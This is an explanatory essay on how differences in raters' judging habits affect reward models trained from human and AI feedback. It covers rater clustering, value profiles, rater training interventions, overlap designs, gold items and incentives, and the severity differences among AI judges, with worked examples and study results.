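A personalized reward model takes information about the rater as input along with the text. It learns whatever predicts that person's judgments, so its reward combines their values with their judging habits. If a rater judges answers by looking for errors, a chatbot trained on this reward might give them cautious answers they don't want.

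Some personalized models learn an embedding for each rater, a list of numbers that summarizes how the person judges, and group raters with similar embeddings. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) did this with OpenAI's summary comparisons, which include rater IDs. They split 21 raters into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The pooled model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the cluster models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time.

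These gains are small, and all three models did little better than chance on data where raters agree with each other about 72% of the time. Shashidhar and colleagues did not compare their clusters with random groups of raters.

The reported similarities are also about what chance would produce. When each rater's embedding had eight numbers, the most similar pair listed had a similarity of 0.80, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Among 21 random lists of eight numbers, about one of the 210 pairs should reach that value. In a run with 40 raters and 16 numbers each, the highest similarity was 0.68, and random lists should again produce about one such pair. The clusters may therefore reflect chance rather than the raters' values or habits.

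*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) has much stronger evidence that the differences it found are stable. One language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them. A second model uses this "value profile" to predict the person's other ratings.

They measure a profile's usefulness by how much it lowers the prediction loss. For example, if a person's past ratings lower the loss from 0.60 to 0.50, and the profile alone lowers it to 0.53, the profile keeps 70% of the usable information. On the four larger datasets, the profiles kept more than 70%. Profiles usually predicted ratings better than demographic information did, except on OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was very informative.

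Sorensen and colleagues also replaced the individual profiles with a few shared ones and assigned each person to the profile that best predicted their ratings. With two shared profiles, they kept 51% of the usable information on OpinionQA and 60% on DICES, where people judge whether chatbot conversations are toxic.

On OpinionQA, one cluster consisted mostly of self-described liberals and the other almost entirely of self-described conservatives, although the method had no access to people's politics. This is good evidence that the two clusters differ in values.

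The DICES clusters cut across demographic groups, and their profiles describe how sensitive people are to toxicity. One profile mentions a "high tolerance for offensive language" and the other "sensitivity to potential harm". Raters with the same values but different severity could produce the same two clusters. The first language model had to describe values, so it would have described strictness as a value too. With four clusters, some profiles mention context and intent, which are harder to explain by severity alone.

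In another test, a language model correctly matched two profiles to two sets of predicted ratings 80–96% of the time, depending on the dataset. This shows that the predictions follow the wording of the profiles, but not that the profiles describe people correctly. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values may fit the same ratings and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

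### Telling values from scoring habits

To find out what a cluster reflects, researchers need situations where values and habits lead to different results.

| Test | Expected if only severity differs | Expected if values differ |
|---|---|---|
| Account for each rater's severity before forming clusters | Clusters add little to predictions | Clusters still improve predictions |
| Have raters compare outputs instead of scoring them | Clusters agree | Clusters often disagree |
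| Have raters score something unrelated, such as spelling | The strict cluster is strict here too | The clusters score alike |
| Ask what the AI system should have done | Clusters want the same thing | Clusters want different things |

The first test can use existing data if raters have judged enough of the same outputs. It would be worth running on DICES, because knowing a person's average score accounted for much of the improvement that *PEBS* found on PRISM. But the test would miss a real difference in values if some raters score every conversation as more toxic because they want a chatbot to avoid more conversations.

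Comparisons have the same limitation, because two people can rank conversations identically and still disagree about where a chatbot should stop. Comparisons also can't rule out every habit, such as looking only for errors.

The spelling test relies on the first of Shah and colleagues' assumptions, that people keep the same habits across similar tasks. A rater who is strict about toxicity but relaxed about spelling would appear to have different values, even if the strictness came from the guidelines of an earlier moderation job.

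Asking raters what the system should have done is the most direct of the four, because it doesn't use the rating scale. Suppose one DICES cluster calls a conversation toxic and the other doesn't. If both want the chatbot to give the same reply next time, they differ in how they use the word "toxic". If one wants a refusal and the other wants the joke to stay, they probably differ in values. The answers are still judgments, and raters may name the reply they think the developers want. The result is therefore more convincing if the answers also predict which chatbot raters choose for their own use.

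## Reducing strategy differences when feedback is collected

Developers can design the task so that raters judge in more similar ways, instead of correcting their judgments afterwards. A statistical correction requires a model of raters' judging habits and enough judgments from each rater to fit it, while a clear instruction can work from the first judgment. But changing the task can also affect what raters report about their values.

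| Intervention | What it can change | What it does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Showing raters a relevant quantity | Mistakes in working out that quantity | How much the quantity should count |
| Training raters in one rule | The rule they apply | Whether the rule is a good one |
| Rewording the question | What raters pay attention to | Habits that fit any wording, such as strictness |
| Giving raters outputs in common | Whether developers can compare raters | How raters judge |
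| Gold items and bonuses | Effort and attention | Habits that the author of the answer key shares |
| Using one AI judge for everything | Differences between raters | The judge's own habits |

### Two ways to compare stretches of behavior

Some of the best evidence on prevention comes from tasks where raters compare two short stretches of an agent's behavior, such as a vehicle's first few moves. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two rules that a rater might follow. The first is to prefer the stretch with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected along the way. The second is to prefer the stretch with the lower regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. If chance plays no role, regret is

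$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for move $t$ and $V^*(s)$ is the most that the agent can still earn from position $s$.

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, which is five moves away. One three-move path heads away from the destination and picks up a coin, and another heads towards the destination.

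| Path | Partial return | Best possible final total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the destination, with a coin | −2 | −2 + 50 − 8 = 40 | 5 |
| Towards the destination | −3 | −3 + 50 − 2 = 45 | 0 |

With the usual logistic formula, a rater who judges by partial return picks the first path 73% of the time, and one who judges by regret picks the second 99% of the time. Both want the vehicle to finish with as many points as possible, so they have the same values and differ only in strategy.

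Regret resembles the advantage function that MacGlashan and colleagues used to explain why praise fades. But regret compares behavior with the best possible behavior instead of the learner's current behavior, so the standard doesn't change as the learner improves.

Most reward learning assumes that people choose by partial return. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's real choices better and led to better policies. They also suspected that training raters or changing the interface could move people towards either rule.

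### Showing, training and asking

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this suspicion with a delivery game much like the example. They taught participants what everything in the game was worth, so the participants shared a reward function that the researchers knew. Participants then chose between pairs of short paths, under one of three interventions or in a control group:

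- **Showing the quantity.** The screen displayed each path's partial return or regret, without an instruction to use it. Each group had about 40 people.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the quantities and practiced choosing by it, with feedback. Each group had ten people.
- **Changing the question.** "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people.

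The table shows how often people's choices matched the target rule.

| Intervention | Target rule | Control group | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
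| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing raters the quantity had large effects, but developers can't do this without knowing the reward function. Training is practical, and for partial return it worked nearly as well. Training in regret did not carry over to a new game. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people trained in regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return. The control group also already followed regret most of the time, which left less room for improvement.

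Changing the question is easy, but only the effect on partial return was statistically significant. In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, including by luck. Instead, the question moved choices significantly towards regret, which does not count luck. Developers should therefore test a new wording before relying on it.

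The smaller effects are uncertain. The significance tests treat each choice as a separate data point, but each person made about 50 choices, so a few people could account for much of the ten-point effect of the question. The team also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the main question experiment, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks.

Data from the influenced groups usually produced better reward functions than data from the control groups, except when raters were trained in partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute that poor result partly to a lack of comparisons where one path ends early, and adding 50 artificial ones improved it. Without such comparisons, the data can't rule out a reward function in which every move earns 1 point instead of costing 1. This change would add 6 points to every three-move path, so comparisons between those paths would stay the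 same, but the vehicle would now do best by driving around forever. The data can therefore leave the reward undetermined even when raters follow the assumed rule closely.

### Does this train raters to fit the model?

One worry is that developers should adapt the algorithm to people rather than change people to suit it. A rater who has learned a rule may apply it instead of reporting what they think.

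Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they want to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. They also argue that no interface is neutral. Earlier studies found that people judge differently when they know they are training an AI system, so a preference judgment is more like a survey answer than a direct measurement of a stable preference.

They also answer the narrower objection that the interventions merely taught people the game better. If so, the same group's choices should have fitted both rules best, but the group trained in each rule fitted that rule best. This reply is more convincing for partial return than for regret, because the regret lessons may also have improved people's understanding of the game. Only 1 of the 11 people trained in regret was excluded, compared with 9 of 19 in the control group.

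The main reply works in the game because the researchers supplied the values. No one can supply the right values for a chatbot's answers, so developers can't check whether training raters changed only their strategies. For example, teaching raters to ignore tone would correct a habit in someone who overrates confident answers but suppress a value in someone who thinks kindness matters. This is less of a worry if raters serve as what Coyne calls an extension of the designers' judgment than if they are evidence of what a community wants.

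After any training, developers can easily ask raters how much they agree with the rule they were taught. In a survey after the experiment, people trained in regret rated their agreement 6.3 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while those trained in partial return averaged only 4.2. Low agreement would be a sign that raters are applying a rule they don't believe in.

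These effects probably won't be the same size for chatbots, because most chatbot training uses judgments of single answers, where raters reach the same judgment whether they use partial return or regret. The difference between the two could matter more for AI agents that work through many steps.

### Giving raters outputs in common

Training won't make raters identical, so developers still need to compare them. This requires a linked design, in which different raters score some of the same outputs. If one group scores only outputs A and B and another scores only C and D, developers can't tell from the scores alone whether a difference comes from the raters or the outputs.

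| Output | Group 1 | Group 2 | Quality if the groups are equally strict | Quality if Group 2 is two points stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |
| C | – | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| D | – | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Output A is best under one explanation and output C under the other, and more scores of the same kind would never show which explanation is right. But if both groups also scored output E, and Group 1 gave it a 4 while Group 2 gave it a 2, that would support the second explanation.

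A single shared output is weak evidence of how much two raters differ in severity, though, because scores are noisy. If each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ points, where $n$ is the number of outputs the raters share. This is 1.4 points with one shared output and 0.28 with 25.

Overlap uses up judgments that could have covered new outputs. Suppose ten raters can each judge 100 outputs.

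| Assignment | Outputs covered | Standard error of the difference between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per output | 1,000 | No estimate possible |
| Two raters per output, with all pairs of raters equally common | 500 | 0.19 |
| 20 outputs for everyone, and 80 more for each rater alone | 820 | 0.32 |

One rater per output can be enough if developers assign outputs at random and only need differences in severity to average out. If they want to correct for those differences, a small set of outputs rated in common is a good compromise. Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech data has such a set, with 70 comments that each received more than 200 ratings, according to *Rating the Raters*.

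The common set should also be varied. If all the shared outputs are of middling quality, developers can estimate a rater's severity but not how widely the rater spreads scores across the scale. If none of the outputs contains errors, a rater who looks for errors will seem no different from the others. As with BA-DPO, comparisons link raters only through shared pairs that differ in the attribute of interest, and they leave the level common to all raters undetermined.

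### Gold items and pay

A gold item is a task with a known answer that developers hide among ordinary tasks to detect careless raters. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say the answer should be nearly certain, since a "wrong" choice on a toss-up doesn't show whether the rater made an effort. The item should also look like ordinary work, or raters can spot the checks and be careful only on those.

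Liu and colleagues have a reward model select the pairs where it is most confident, and use these as gold items to check raters. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the human label for over 90% of the most confident tenth of the pairs. In an experiment with 90 raters, they compared the gold items with attention checks that tell the rater which option to pick. Raters who passed all the gold items were more accurate on ordinary pairs than those who failed at least one, and this gap was larger than the gap between raters who passed and failed the attention checks. But ordinary pairs have no certain answer, so some of the "inaccurate" raters may have been careful people who judge differently.

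The same problem arises when an expert checks raters' work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater judges carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. The chance that the rater agrees with the expert is then

$$\frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ measures how well the expert's judgments match the rater's careful ones. For a single pair, this match is $4(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $p$ and $p_e$ are the chances that the careful rater and the expert pick the first output, and $\bar{c}$ is the average over pairs.

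Suppose the expert and every careful rater each pick their favorite in every pair 90% of the time. The match is then 0.64 if they have the same favorite and −0.64 if they have opposite ones.

| Rater | Judges carefully | Has the same favorite as the expert | Agrees with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a different strategy | Always | On 75% of pairs | 66% |
| Careless, with the expert's strategy | Half of the time | On all pairs | 66% |

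A developer who looks only at agreement would treat these two raters alike. If pay depends on agreement, the careful rater also has a reason to adopt the expert's strategy. In the earlier example, the cautious answer has fewer errors than the ambitious one but is worse. A key written by someone who counts only errors marks the cautious answer as correct. Raters who want the bonus will learn to count errors and will agree more often on the worse answer. Developers may take this higher agreement as a sign of better data.

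It would help if several people with different strategies wrote the answer key separately and developers kept only the items on which all the writers agreed. Those items would still detect random clicking but would reveal little about a rater's strategy. A key chosen by a reward model has a similar weakness to one person's key, because the model may be confident for a bad reason it learned from earlier raters, such as a response's length.

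Expert checks are also expensive. On three of the four datasets Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked judgments per rater to tell careful raters from careless ones reasonably well, because so many pairs were close calls. They suggest showing raters some pairs twice instead. If a rater who is always careful repeats their answer 95% of the time, one who is careful 80% of the time repeats it 86% of the time. Repeating pairs avoids holding raters to someone else's preferences but, like other consistency checks, misses stable habits such as always picking the longer answer.

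They also compare two ways to pay raters, a fixed bonus for passing a test and pay that rises steadily with measured quality. A rater who expects to pass the test comfortably can reduce their effort until they only just pass. In theory, the developer's loss from not observing effort directly therefore shrinks more slowly with the bonus, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ checked judgments, compared with $1/n$ for rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its value at 100 checks with the bonus, and to 25% with rising pay. Both schemes reward whatever the check measures, so neither corrects a biased key.

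### Do AI judges remove the problem?

If a developer has one language model judge every output, no differences between raters remain. Uniform strictness then does not harm the ranking or the policy. But a tendency to favor certain kinds of answer will affect every judgment, with no other raters to offset it. Differences also return when the developer uses several models or updates the one they have.

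AI judges can differ in strictness much more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI judges from four providers each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below, a range of 219 points. Correlations with the human scores did not reveal these differences, since they were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

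On four sets of English essays, the range across 11 AI judges was 15–33% of the scale, while the two trained people who scored each set differed by about 1% on average. A range across 11 judges will be wider than a gap between two people, but the AI judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large.

New versions changed severity too. A positive number in the table means that the newer model was more lenient.

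| Old model | New model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a developer switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 as the rater between two rounds of feedback, the second round's answers would look 133 points worse even if their quality had not changed. Sending a new chatbot's answers to a stricter team of raters causes the same error.

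Overlap is easy to get with AI judges, because a new version can rescore old outputs. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest required about 100. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the root-mean-square error from 191 to 160 points. Estimating the offset from ten essays reduced it to 167. The remaining error comes partly from noise in the human scores and partly from judges disagreeing about particular essays. Scoring repeatedly with the same judge makes its average score more stable but doesn't remove its bias.

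The audit also examined halo, which occurs when a rater's overall impression influences their scores for separate aspects. Halo makes it harder to tell from the scores how much weight a rater gives each aspect. When AI judges and two people scored the same essays, no AI judge showed more halo than the more affected person. A first comparison had suggested that AI judges might show more halo than trained people, but it used different exams for the two groups. Sunkavalli considers the question of which group shows more halo open. Having the AI judge score each aspect in a separate request roughly halved the effect.

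AI judges can also differ from people in ways that a single severity correction would miss. *Rating the Raters* placed nine language models on the severity scale from the human hate speech ratings. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person did, but the size of the difference depended on the question and the group a comment targeted. For example, all nine were especially ready to flag comments about Muslims, and most were less ready to flag comments about gay people. Four models also became stricter about what counts as hateful when the researchers reversed the question order.

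People and AI judges also struggle with different cases. Cong and colleagues compared their eight human raters of news summaries with 17 small open models. For each summary and criterion, they measured how far the scores were from the Rasch model's predictions. These deviations correlated at only 0.145 between people and AI judges, compared with 0.37 for estimated quality. The AI judges had large deviations more often than people on consistency with the article (75% of summaries against 51%), but less often on coherence (35% against 57%).

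The models in these comparisons are not among the strongest available today, so the differences may now be larger or smaller. Developers who combine human and AI ratings should have both kinds of rater judge some of the same outputs, covering each criterion and the main types of content.
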